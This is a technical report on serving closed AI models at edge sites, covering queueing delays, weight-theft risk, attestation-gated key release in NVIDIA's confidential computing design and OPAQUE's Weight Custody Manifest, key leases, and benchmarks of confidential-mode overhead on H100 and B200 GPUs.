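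Anthropic, which develops closed models, has committed to spending $11.6bn with Akamai over seven years, according to *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership* (Kelly, 2026). The stated purpose is to meet demand for work on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. Large models normally run on GPUs or other specialised chips, so the deal is not evidence that Anthropic plans to serve Claude from Akamai's sites.

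### Who offers confidential mode

The RTX PRO 6000 supports confidential mode. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced in June that Google Cloud was offering a preview of this mode on G4 machines, which pair the GPU with AMD processors. The preview was available in every region that has ordinary G4 machines. Companies can also set up the same protection on their own servers. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a Dell server with eight of these GPUs and two AMD processors running SEV-SNP.

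Akamai's GPU documentation does not mention confidential mode, and a search found no statement from the company offering it. Akamai may offer it privately to large customers, but a model owner reading its public material has no reason to assume that it is available. Google has cloud regions in or near many of the same cities, including Frankfurt, London, Mumbai, Tokyo and Singapore. Where those regions have G4 machines, a model owner can use this GPU in confidential mode about as close to its users as Akamai could offer it without that protection.

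Telephone companies are building similar networks. In March 2026 AT&T, Cisco and NVIDIA presented a plan to connect AT&T's mobile network directly to RTX PRO 6000 GPUs in buildings that Cisco manages. The deployment covers six regional data centres, fewer than Akamai's 20 cities, according to ABI Research's *NVIDIA Launches AI Grid Initiative with AT&T, Comcast, and Other Major Telcos*. The first uses are in a Dallas entertainment district, where cameras watch for spills and blocked paths, and at a Louisiana oilfield services company, which is testing licence plate recognition and intrusion detection, according to Fierce Network's *AT&T, Cisco put AI Grid to work at the network edge*.

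AT&T presents the system as "zero-trust", a term for networks that check every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. These checks don't hide a running model from the people who manage the server, and the published account doesn't mention confidential mode. Shawn Hakl of AT&T argued for his company's approach by saying, "You can't manage or secure a network you don't control." A model owner renting space on these machines could raise the same objection, because the owner doesn't control them.

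NVIDIA's partners have about 100,000 network buildings that could in principle hold GPUs. In *GTC 2026 NVIDIA Vision for the Future of Telcos*, Counterpoint Research doubts that AI hardware at thousands of mobile phone masts would pay for itself and expects most operators to choose fewer edge sites.

Akash Network, a marketplace where independent providers bid to run customers' software, has the clearest public offer of confidential GPUs on scattered outside hardware. Its documentation covers confidential workloads on CPUs and GPUs, with attestation that customers can request at any time. Its published list of suitable GPUs includes the H100 and B200 but not the RTX PRO 6000. Akash is also not an edge network in the usual sense, since the hardware is wherever the providers happen to have put it.

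### Why a small site can be slower

A nearby site with few GPUs can keep users waiting longer than a distant region with many, because requests arrive unevenly. The simplest formula for the delay is

*response time = service time / (1 − load)*

Service time is how long a job takes when nothing is ahead of it, and load is the share of time that the server is busy. With an average service time of 50 milliseconds, a job takes 100 milliseconds on average at 50 percent load and 250 at 80 percent. These figures come from the formula that Sharma and colleagues used for vehicles, written in terms of load. If every job's service time were exactly 50 milliseconds instead of varying at random, the average wait would be half as long, and the total at 80 percent load would be 150 milliseconds.

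Ali-Eldin, Wang and Shenoy (2021), in *The Hidden cost of the Edge*, used queueing theory to compare edge and cloud computing and tested the results with a realistic application and real cloud workloads. They found that even at moderate load, queues at the edge could cancel the benefit of a shorter network path or make the edge slower overall than the cloud, which they call performance inversion.

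Inversion happens because a cloud region can serve everyone from one shared queue. A request there waits only when every server is busy, but a request at a busy edge site may wait while a server in the next city is idle. Waseem and Ali-Eldin (2026), in *Modeling Tradeoffs between mobility, cost, and performance in Edge Computing*, point to the standard result that when load is close to 100 percent, pooling *k* servers makes waits *k* times shorter than giving each server its own queue.

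For ten servers and 50-millisecond jobs, the standard formulas give these average response times, before any network delay:

| Load | Ten separate sites | One pool of ten | Extra delay at separate sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71 ms | 50 ms | 21 ms |
| 50% | 100 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| 80% | 250 ms | 60 ms | 190 ms |
| 90% | 500 ms | 83 ms | 417 ms |

Edge sites saved 26 milliseconds per round trip in the 5G measurements and 64 in Singapore. The separate sites are faster overall only while load is below about 34 percent with the smaller saving, or about 56 percent with the larger. For a job that takes half a second, the limit falls to about 11 percent even with the larger saving. Owners of large models are therefore the most likely to find nearby GPUs too expensive when lightly used and too slow when heavily used.

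Language models do not fit the formula exactly, because a GPU can process many requests together. In Akamai's Los Angeles test, the 4-bit model took 48 milliseconds to produce its first token with one request, 94 with 100 requests, and 3,663 with 200. The 8-bit version took only 139 milliseconds with 200 requests, so the jump may have come from a software setting rather than the card's own limit. In either case, delay can stay low until a server reaches some limit and then rise sharply, and a site with one or two cards has little spare capacity when that happens.

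Adding capacity solves the problem at a price. Suppose each of *k* sites receives an average of λ requests per second, at random and independently of the others. The number arriving in a given second typically varies from the average by about √λ. To handle all but the busiest few percent of moments, Waseem and Ali-Eldin allow for twice that variation:

*edge capacity = k(λ + 2√λ)*

*cloud capacity = kλ + 2√(kλ)*

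A single cloud region receiving 2,000 requests per second needs capacity for 2,089. Splitting that load across 20 sites receiving 100 each raises the total capacity needed to 2,400, or 15 percent more than the single region. With 80 sites receiving 25 each, the total is 2,800, or 34 percent more. The gap widens when some sites are much busier than others, or when operators cannot predict which sites will be busy.

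Users who move around face another source of delay. When a vehicle passes from one site's area to the next, the new site may need the data from the vehicle's unfinished job. Waseem and Ali-Eldin cite measurements on live 5G networks in which delays for streaming services rose by up to 14.5 times during such handovers. This may affect a delivery robot crossing a city, but not someone using a chatbot at home.

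Edge sites did better than a central cluster in a more recent test by the American cable company Comcast. According to NVIDIA, Comcast ran a small voice model on four RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, first in one central cluster and then with one GPU at each of four sites. During a burst of conversations, the four sites kept the delay below 500 milliseconds and produced 42,362 tokens per second, 81 percent more than in normal traffic, while the central cluster's output fell. The four sites' cost per token was lower than the central cluster's by 53 percent in normal traffic and 76 percent in the burst.

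The explanation is partly sound, because with a fixed limit of 500 milliseconds, every millisecond saved on the network is available for queueing, so the GPUs can run at higher load. Pooling also helps little when a burst hits every site at once, as this one did. But separate queues should not beat a shared one by themselves, so the central cluster must have lost time to its network connection or to the way Comcast set it up. NVIDIA doesn't give the distance to the cluster or say how evenly the burst was spread over the four sites. It also sells the GPUs and promotes this kind of network, so the result is better evidence that edge sites can work well for small voice models than that they usually beat a well-run cloud region.

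Software can recover some of the benefit of pooling by sending requests from a busy site to a quieter one. NVIDIA's design does this, and Akamai directs each request to the nearest suitable GPU region. A redirected request travels farther, which uses up some of the time the edge was supposed to save.

### More sites, more chances to steal the weights

Redirecting requests works only if the second site already has the model. A 700-gigabyte file takes more than nine minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so operators normally store a copy at each site in advance. If the model is closed, each copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights unless the owner has encrypted it.

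The number of copies of a model in GPU memory depends mainly on the number of GPUs. A model with 49 billion 4-bit weights takes up about 25 gigabytes, so it fits on one RTX card, and 160 cards can hold 160 copies whether they are in one building or spread over 20 cities. Spreading them out means more buildings to guard. It also means more machines, because small sites need extra capacity. A model that fills a whole server needs at least one server at every site, however few people use it there.

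Suppose each site has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a theft that exposes the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 0.3 percent with three cloud regions, 2 percent with 20 sites, and about 99 percent if every one of Akamai's 4,350 edge locations holds a copy. These figures are only an illustration. Waseem and Ali-Eldin note that scattered servers lack the controlled access and physical security of a large data centre, so the risk at each edge site is likely to be higher than at a cloud region.

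More sites also mean more technicians with a reason to open the racks, and often more companies employing them. In AT&T's network, a model owner would depend on AT&T for the connection and on Cisco for the building. Even with confidential mode on, a technician could attempt a physical attack such as TEE.fail.

Each machine also needs security updates to its firmware, drivers and host software. One unpatched flaw can affect every site that runs the same version, so the risks are less independent than the calculation assumes. The owner can refuse to send the key to a machine whose attestation shows an out-of-date version. The site then cannot serve the model until someone updates the machine, and its users again have to wait for responses from a server farther away.

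## A key released only to an approved machine: NVIDIA's reference design and the Weight Custody Manifest

*Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, an NVIDIA reference design last updated in June 2026, covers running closed models on machines that the model owner does not control. The owner ships the weights as an encrypted file, and a key service releases the decryption key only after the machine passes attestation.

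NVIDIA aims the design at companies that want to run a leading model in their own server rooms. Besides data protection, NVIDIA's *Introduction* lists less dependence on services that charge per use and more predictable costs at high volume as motives. The same design could serve an edge site, with the edge provider as platform operator, although the *Introduction* doesn't list lower delay as a motive.

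### From an encrypted file to a running model

The model owner first builds a disk image for the confidential virtual machine. Under the rules in NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image contains the inference server, the software that requests the key, and a few supporting parts such as GPU libraries. Remote login is off. The owner records the image's measurements, which are the fingerprints that the hardware should compute when the image starts.

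The owner also encrypts the weights and writes a key-release policy, which lists the hardware, firmware and software that may receive the key. The encrypted weights can be shipped inside the image, stored on the operator's storage or downloaded after startup.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the remaining steps:

1. The platform operator sets up the firmware, the host software and the GPU's confidential mode, then launches the owner's image as a confidential virtual machine.
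2. The verifier, a program that judges the machine's evidence, issues a nonce, which is a fresh random number.
3. Software inside the virtual machine collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU, along with the image's measurements, all tied to the nonce.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy and with reference values, the measurements that an approved machine should produce.
5. The key service confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided.
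6. The key service sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the inference server starts accepting requests.

NVIDIA tested the design on Dell servers, each with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, the card that Akamai rents out. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, two products from the security company Fortanix handled attestation and stored the keys. NVIDIA's configuration profile for these servers gives each confidential virtual machine a single GPU, so the model and its working data must fit in 96 gigabytes. At four bits per weight, that limits the model to about 190 billion weights. Larger models need other hardware, such as the B200 or B300, which NVIDIA supports in confidential groups of up to eight.

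### What would go wrong without each check

The nonce prevents replay attacks, in which an operator records the evidence from launching an approved machine, then starts a modified one and sends the recording. The verifier rejects the recording because it contains an old nonce.

Leaving out the image measurements would be worse, because the operator could start its own image on genuine, fully sealed hardware, receive the key and write the decrypted weights to a disk. NVIDIA's design measures each stage of startup, so a change to the bootloader, kernel, drivers or inference server changes the measurements. Launch settings matter too, and one test in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires a refusal if even the number of virtual processors differs from the approved build.

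The verifier checks firmware because a genuine chip may be running an old version with a known flaw. It also checks that security features are on. For example, a virtual machine that allowed debugging from outside could expose its memory to the host even if every program inside it matched the approved measurements.

Without GPU evidence, an operator could also attach a GPU with confidential mode off to a properly sealed virtual machine, and the weights would lose their protection as soon as the machine copied them to the GPU. NVIDIA's GPUs also have a developer mode, and NVIDIA's release notes (2025) explain that attestation fails when it detects this mode.

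The GPU's evidence is not enough by itself, either. According to a reply in an NVIDIA forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of its firmware and fuses, but NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the kernel driver, which runs in the virtual machine and controls the GPU. A modified driver could copy the weights on their way to the GPU while the GPU's evidence still looked valid, so the CPU-side measurements must cover the driver. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the CPU and GPU evidence together.

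Revocation data lists the certificates a chip maker has withdrawn, for instance because someone stole the signing key behind them. A verifier that didn't check this list would accept evidence forged with a key already known to be stolen. The check cannot detect a theft that nobody has noticed, which is why attacks such as TEE.fail that lead to forged attestations are so damaging.

The last check prevents an operator from forwarding an approved machine's evidence and reading the key that comes back. Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's key management service, does this by encrypting the released key with a public key included in the evidence. The matching private key stays inside the confidential virtual machine, so only that machine can decrypt the released key.

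The sample policy in Microsoft's worked example requires a genuine AMD processor running SEV-SNP and a machine that meets Azure's standard for confidential virtual machines. Neither condition identifies the software. Azure separately limits which virtual machine may request the key, but a customer who administered that machine could install a program that copied the weights. To prevent this, the model's owner would have to add the software's measurements to the policy.

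Containers, which are packaged programs that share one operating system, create a similar gap. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes confidential machines that start containers after launch. Attestation covers only what the hardware measured at launch, so two containers on one machine have the same attestation, and either could request the other's key. Confidential AI had to add a separate proof of which container was requesting the key. NVIDIA's virtual-machine design avoids the problem by including the inference server in the measured image.

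NVIDIA requires tests of both successful and failed launches. For example, an unapproved image, a GPU outside confidential mode and expired certificates must each lead to a refusal. However, the validation in the configuration profile for the Dell servers lists only successes: the virtual machine starts, attestation passes, the key service releases a test key and the model answers requests. Those results show that the parts work together, but an owner would still want to see the refusals on the machines that will run its model.

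### Who controls the machine, the data and the key

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control so that no party should be able to take what belongs to another. The model owner controls the weights, the image and the key-release policy, and has no access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs. The customer decides who may use the service, what data may enter it and how long to keep the results, but never sees the unencrypted weights, the keys or the model's internals.

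The platform operator runs the host, network and storage. It installs firmware and launches virtual machines, but it cannot read the weights, the keys or the memory of a running confidential virtual machine. The key-release authority maintains the reference values, configures the verifier and the key service, and keeps an audit record of key releases. By default, it does not administer the host or the virtual machine.

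A company that runs a licensed model in its own server room is both customer and platform operator. Combining those roles doesn't expose the weights, because neither role has access to them. If the company were also the key-release authority, the weights would no longer be protected, because whoever edits the list of approved measurements can approve an image that copies the weights.

The location of the key service therefore matters. In NVIDIA's sequence, the owner loads its keys into an on-premises key service. NVIDIA gives the model owner control of the key policy and the customer control of the infrastructure, but the owner needs assurance that the customer's administrators cannot change the policy on equipment in their own building. Fortanix also offers its products as an online service, which NVIDIA describes as an option for trials and managed services.

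NVIDIA says the parties do not need to read all of each other's source code. They can instead agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules, and reserve source reviews or outside audits for high-security deployments. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommended that every party be able to audit the program and rebuild it. This stricter rule matters most to the customer, because attestation does not show them what the approved program does with a prompt.

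### What the design does not cover

NVIDIA lists several remaining threats, two of which mainly affect the customer. A model owner could supply a malicious image, which would pass attestation because the owner also decides which images are approved. An application could also log prompts and answers, and then memory encryption would not keep them private.

Vulnerable inference code threatens the weights directly. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component that can read the weights to run inside the attested boundary. This includes the inference server, which also processes whatever users send. An attacker who exploits a bug in the server with a specially written request may be able to read the weights, and attestation will still succeed because the server is running the exact software the owner approved.

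NVIDIA's profile blocks general internet access from the virtual machine, which makes it harder for an outside attacker to send the weights anywhere. But the profile makes the platform operator and the security team responsible for those network rules, so the rules don't protect against an operator who finds the bug first. The owner would need to build similar restrictions into the image.

The design also does not protect against a compromised administrator of the verifier or the key service, or against side channels, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as its timing or its pattern of memory use. A thief using a side channel needs to read only the key, typically 32 bytes, because the encrypted weights are already on the operator's disk. Reading the weights themselves, which run to tens of gigabytes, might take impractically long. Physical attacks, which NVIDIA also excludes,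 are likewise more useful to a thief who needs only the key.

Finally, the operator can refuse service by turning off the machine, blocking its network connection or declining to launch the virtual machine. The owner then loses business, but the operator does not gain access to the weights.

### Whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted

NVIDIA's documents describe GPU memory protection in different terms. In one article, NVIDIA promises "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on confidential GPUs from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the later Blackwell generation. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU decrypts incoming data into "internal protected storage". The reference design also uses the word "protected" for the memory, which could mean that the GPU encrypts the memory or only that it blocks outside access.

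In its 2025 release notes, NVIDIA states that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts data passing between the GPU and its external memory chips. The entries for the H100 and B200 describe encrypted transfers between the virtual machine and the GPU, but do not say that the GPU's memory is encrypted.

Gu and colleagues found that the H100's own memory holds plain text, so "memory-encrypted" is accurate only for the main processor's memory. It is less clear whether the B200 encrypts its own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says the Blackwell generation encrypts GPU memory, but NVIDIA's release notes confirm this only for the RTX card, without ruling it out for the B200. NVIDIA does encrypt the B200's links to other GPUs. Until NVIDIA is more explicit, an owner using B200s should rely on blocked access to GPU memory, not on its encryption.

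The difference makes sense because the RTX card's memory chips are separate parts on the circuit board. A thief could attach probes to their wiring much more easily than open the package that holds an H100's or B200's processor and memory. The cheaper card therefore has encryption where a lightly guarded edge site most needs it.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

NVIDIA's design leaves the format of the key-release policy to whichever key manager a company chooses. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a proposed common format called the Weight Custody Manifest, with a draft specification, a software kit and a public test suite (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said the manifest "protects the model from the customer" and contrasted this with existing confidential AI,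 though NVIDIA's design already had the same aim in June.

A manifest identifies a particular set of weights and the conditions for unlocking them. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique describes the manifest's policy, which lists the approved measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence that a machine must provide. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, must both sign the policy, so neither can change the conditions alone.

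The key service, which OPAQUE calls a key broker, also stores the identity of the manifest it is supposed to enforce. Otherwise a thief could write a more permissive manifest, sign it with new keys and send it with the request. The signatures would be mathematically valid even though they came from the wrong people.

The exchange itself resembles NVIDIA's, and the broker encrypts the model key for the attested machine, as Azure Key Vault does.

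Siddique ran a demonstration with two requests. The first contained the approved measurement, and the broker returned a placeholder key. The second contained a different measurement, as a request from a modified inference server would, and the broker refused it because that measurement was not on the list.

The public test suite has 91 checks across four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), and the reference software passes them all. The checks cover signatures, key release, what happens after release, and the lineage of models derived from the original. They use synthetic evidence and certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. So a pass shows that the software applies its rules correctly to the test inputs, but not that it reads a real chip's evidence correctly or that the chip protects the secrets stored on it.

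OPAQUE also reports running the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. This is better evidence that the system works with real equipment, but OPAQUE ran the tests itself, and a completed exchange does not show that the system can resist an attack. The company also reports that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps others check that they have the published software, but does not show whether the software is secure.

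Siddique calls the 91 checks a self-test, not a certification. He warns that attestation will not stop an approved inference server from exporting weights if the server has a function for doing so. Pogorelec points out that the broker cannot distinguish a signature made by genuine hardware from one made with a key that an attacker has extracted.

### Withdrawing permission from a running machine

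NVIDIA's design releases the key at startup. If the model owner later disables the key, decryption must fail the next time the virtual machine starts to pass NVIDIA's acceptance test. A machine that is already running has the decrypted weights in memory, so an operator who expected to lose permission could avoid restarting it. NVIDIA recommends regular attestation, but a failed check protects the owner only if something then stops the model.

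Time limits on attestation do not by themselves revoke a key that has already been released. For example, an attestation token from Microsoft's Azure service is valid for eight hours, which limits only how long a machine can use that token to request a key.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, recommends treating key release as a renewable lease. The machine has to keep presenting fresh evidence, and the lease expires when the evidence no longer matches the approved state. The Weight Custody Manifest similarly requires the machine to renew its authorization on schedule. If the machine fails to, it must stop serving and wipe the key. It also has to erase the decrypted weights, since they are usable without the key.

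A lease cannot recover weights that someone has already copied. It is useful when a contract ends, or when researchers find a flaw that the operator has not yet exploited. The approved software enforces the lease, so an attacker who has taken over the inference server could ignore the expiry.

The length of the lease determines how well the site copes with a lost connection. If a lease lasts *L* hours and the machine renews it every *r* hours, an outage that begins just before a renewal leaves *L* − *r* hours of service:

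*shortest outage that stops the site = L − r*

*longest use after the owner withdraws permission = L*

The second figure applies when the operator cuts the connection just after a renewal to avoid receiving a refusal. If the connection stays up, the machine learns of the refusal within *r* hours. These examples show the range:

| Lease | Renewal | Shortest outage that stops the site | Longest use after withdrawal |
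|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 1 hour |
| 8 hours | Every hour | 7 hours | 8 hours |
| 7 days | Every day | 6 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | Every day | 29 days | 30 days |

The calculation depends on the virtual machine having the correct time. If the machine relied on the host's clock, the operator could slow that clock and extend the lease. Siddique therefore tells deployment teams to tie the renewal rules to a suitable time source.

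Leases also make every site depend on the key service to keep running. In NVIDIA's design, an outage of that service stops machines from starting, but machines that already have their keys can continue. With leases, those machines can continue only until their leases expire. A long enough outage would shut down the model at every site, even if all the GPUs still worked.

### Sites that lose their connection

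Some edge sites are offline for long periods, and others never connect to the internet. Microsoft warns that such sites cannot rely on live threat detection, policy updates or revocation. They have to check evidence and enforce the rules locally. Microsoft advises running risky operations only where the hardware can protect the assets and provide acceptable evidence, and otherwise postponing them or checking again.

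Local checking requires local copies of reference data. NVIDIA provides online services for GPU attestation, reference values and certificate status. In its reference design, NVIDIA tells operators of isolated sites to store the GPU reference data in advance. The stored data does not include certificate revocations made after it was downloaded, so the site may continue to accept compromised hardware. When the data expires, NVIDIA's tests require attestation to fail, so a machine that restarts cannot get its key or run the model until someone brings in new data.

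An isolated site also needs its own key service, which puts the key in the same building as the encrypted weights. Confidential AI's design reduces the risk by running the key broker inside a confidential virtual machine, so the local administrator cannot read the keys. But the broker and the model then rely on the same kind of protection, and a physical attack that defeats it could expose both.

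Microsoft's guidance also covers where the model files came from. An approved machine can still load a tampered model, so Microsoft wants evidence of how each file was built and delivered, in addition to attestation of the machine. This evidence mostly protects the customer from a bad model, and much of the guidance likewise has the customer verify the system. A model owner worried that the customer might steal the model would have to decide for itself whether to release the key, or leave that decision to an independent party.

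### When a firmware update stops a site

Suppose an edge provider has 20 sites, all serving the same closed model at 60 percent load. The servers' processor maker releases firmware that fixes a security flaw. The provider installs it overnight at five sites and restarts the machines there.

Each confidential virtual machine starts normally and presents its evidence, which now includes the new firmware version. The owner's reference values include only the old version, so the verifier reports a mismatch, the key service refuses the request and the weights stay encrypted. The five sites cannot serve the model, even though the new firmware made them safer.

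Their requests go to the other 15 sites, where load rises from 60 to 80 percent. By the simple queueing formula used for Akamai's network, the average response time for a 50-millisecond job doubles from 125 to 250 milliseconds. The added 125 milliseconds is more than the 26 or 64 milliseconds that an edge site saved over a cloud region in the 5G and Singapore measurements. If the provider had updated ten sites at once, the remaining ten would have received more work than they could process.

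The owner can prevent this by approving the new version first. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires the parties to test a firmware update and add its reference values before the key service releases production keys to updated machines. During the rollout, the policy accepts both versions, so sites can update one at a time.

While the owner's list includes both firmware versions, a dishonest operator can keep a machine on the flawed one and still receive the key. Removing the old version quickly prevents this, but it also stops any honest site that has not updated yet, either at its next restart or when its lease is due for renewal. A more serious flaw gives the owner more reason to remove the old version early, which leaves sites less time to prepare.

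According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, servers with Hopper GPUs that have updated to firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. A site that updates before the owner approves the new version may therefore have to wait for that approval.

A machine can fail attestation without anyone attacking it or even updating it. An NVIDIA advisory describes Hopper GPUs that technicians had repaired by permanently disabling faulty memory channels. The GPUs worked normally, but the repair changed their measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the new values. Attestation failed until operators upgraded the driver. Google Cloud also lists a known issue in which GPU attestation may fail because of a mismatched measurement, and Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix.

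An owner could avoid some of these stoppages by accepting any firmware above a minimum version. New releases would then pass without separate approval, but the owner would be trusting software it had never tested. Azure Key Vault's policy language can only check whether two values are equal, so owners using it have to list every version they accept.

How much a refusal disrupts users also depends on where else the model can run. If they can fall back on the owner's cloud servers, a refusal may add only a few tens of milliseconds to each request, provided those servers have spare capacity. The owner can then use short leases and exact version lists. A hospital or factory with no outside connection has no such fallback, so its contract is likely to require longer leases and a locally stored key. Those terms give a dishonest operator more time with a machine the owner can no longer check.

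## Confidential mode switched on and off: benchmarks on NVIDIA H100 and B200

Once a model is running, confidential mode lowers throughput, the number of tokens the machine produces per second across all users. For models that stay loaded on the GPU, researchers have measured losses from less than 1 percent to almost half, and much of the difference comes from the serving software. The loss can be greater when weights must be moved to the GPU repeatedly. In one test, confidential mode lowered throughput by only 2.5 percent but delayed the first token by 64 milliseconds, as much as the Singapore edge node saved per round trip.

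### A rented H100

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a Google Cloud machine type that has one H100, with confidential mode on and off. They work at Anonym, an advertising technology company owned by Mozilla. They used two open models: Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion weights, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

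In the first test they sent requests at a fixed rate, 10 per second to Mistral-7B and 5 per second to the Qwen model.

| Model | Measure | Ordinary | Confidential | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Average time to first token | 280 s | 341 s | +21.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Total tokens per second | 1,459 | 1,239 | −15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average time to first token | 395 s | 504 s | +27.8% |
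| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Total tokens per second | 994 | 820 | −17.5% |

The study gives the throughput gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides by the confidential rate instead of the ordinary one.

The times to first token are indeed in seconds. Even without protection, the average request to Mistral-7B waited more than four and a half minutes, because the GPU could not keep up. The other figures imply answers of about 1,000 tokens, so the GPU was finishing about 1.5 requests per second while 10 arrived. In a queue that only grows, the average wait is proportional to 1/μ − 1/λ, where μ is the number of requests finished per second and λ the number arriving. The fall in throughput alone would therefore lengthen the wait by 21 percent for Mistral-7B and 26 percent for the Qwen model, close to the 21.8 and 27.8 percent that Wang and colleagues measured. Their measured increases thus mostly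 reflect the loss of throughput and are a poor guide to how long a user of a lightly loaded server would wait.

The second test kept a fixed number of requests in progress by starting a new one whenever one finished. With 100 in progress, Mistral-7B completed 1.54 requests per second in ordinary mode and 1.32 in confidential mode. The larger model reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second with 32 in progress in confidential mode, and 1.01 with 40 in progress in ordinary mode. At 32 requests, the median time to first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode, because only the confidential machine was full. Once both machines were full, the difference shrank to 9.7 percent.

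With 32 and 48 requests in progress, Mistral-7B produced its first token about a fifth sooner in confidential mode. Encryption cannot have caused this speedup, and the reason is unknown because Wang and colleagues did not profile the software. It is therefore risky to rely on any single first-token figure from this test. The time Mistral-7B took to complete an answer is a steadier measure, and it was 12 to 16 percent longer in confidential mode at every load.

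They suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity on similar machines. That is sensible for this setup, but the loss on an H100 varies. *Confidential LLM Inference*, by researchers at ETH Zurich, reports a throughput loss of only 4 to 8 percent on the same kind of GPU, and the loss shrank with longer prompts and larger batches of requests.

### Stock and tuned software on the B200

Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight B200 GPUs and ran each test twice on the same machine, disks and GPUs, changing only the GPUs' confidential mode and the virtual machine's Intel TDX protection. Both work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so benefits from low overhead figures, though they also published the high ones.

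One of the largest throughput losses was for Qwen3-8B, a small model, on one GPU with the released version of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 34 to 39 percent with 16 to 64 requests at a time. With a modified version of SGLang, the loss for Qwen2.5-72B, also on one GPU, was at most 0.6 percent with 1 to 32 requests at a time. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2 percent and the largest was 6.5 percent.

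The two models differ in size by a factor of nine, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the modification. Much of the delay from confidential mode is a fixed amount of time per token, which matters less when a large model already takes a long time to produce each one. A better measure is the time per token on a single GPU, which the modification cut from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63. Asad and Grunseid report that the lower figure matches ordinary mode.

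The study's headline loss of 1 to 3 percent is for tuned software. One of the models tested was MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights and answered 32 requests at a time, with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. Its median loss over repeated runs was about 3 percent on eight GPUs and 1.5 percent on four. Two single runs of the same eight-GPU test gave 4.8 and 1.1 percent, so small differences elsewhere in the study may be noise.

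NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports similar results for the B300, a later Blackwell GPU. NVIDIA, again testing its own product, found that confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent across 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, using modified serving software and a model with 397 billion weights.

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, found much larger losses on an H200, an H100 with more memory. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on an early 2025 version of NVIDIA's own serving software and mention no changes to suit confidential mode. Each token took 74 percent longer in confidential mode with one request at a time and 35 percent longer with 64. They report throughput overheads of 62.8 and 35.0 percent for the same tests, but a 74 percent rise in time per token is too small to cut throughput by 63 percent. The figures are consistent if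 the researchers, like Wang and colleagues, divided the drop in throughput by the confidential rate. The loss would then be about 39 percent with one request and 26 percent with 64. The confidential machine also ran security software from Scontain, where some of the researchers work, but this made no measurable difference to speed.

### Where the extra time goes

Confidential mode hardly slows calculation on the GPU itself. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that a B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed in confidential mode. The lost time comes from sending commands to the GPU, copying data to and from it, and moving data between GPUs.

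The main processor must send the GPU a command to start each small piece of work. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 microseconds per command in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, which sends commands over an encrypted channel. A model may need nearly 200 commands for every token, so the extra 12 microseconds or so per command can add up. On a confidential group of eight GPUs, each command took about 31 microseconds.

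Copying data to and from the GPU is slower too. In the B200 test, a single processor core did all the encryption for each GPU, at about 10 gigabytes per second. Adding software threads did not help, and with 16 threads, copying to the GPU slowed to 5.4 gigabytes per second. This limit matters little while a model is answering, because its weights are already on the GPU and only small amounts of data move.

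Waiting for copies is a bigger problem. In ordinary mode, the server prepares the next step while the last token is still being copied back from the GPU. In confidential mode, it has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. With Qwen3-8B and 64 requests, the GPU was busy 74 percent of the time in ordinary mode and 57 percent in confidential mode.

Traffic between GPUs only matters for models spread over several of them. Encryption reduced the speed of direct copies between B200s by 11 to 18 percent and raised the delay of a short message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Software cannot remove this overhead, but it can reduce the traffic. In tests with 256-token answers, pairs of GPUs running MiniMax-M2.7 split each attention calculation, which relates words to one another, and had to exchange results at every layer. The performance loss from confidential mode grew from 9.0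 percent with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5 percent with 32,000-token prompts. With a 397-billion-weight Qwen model, each GPU did the attention calculations for its own requests, and the loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent as prompts grew.

### Recording a whole step as one graph

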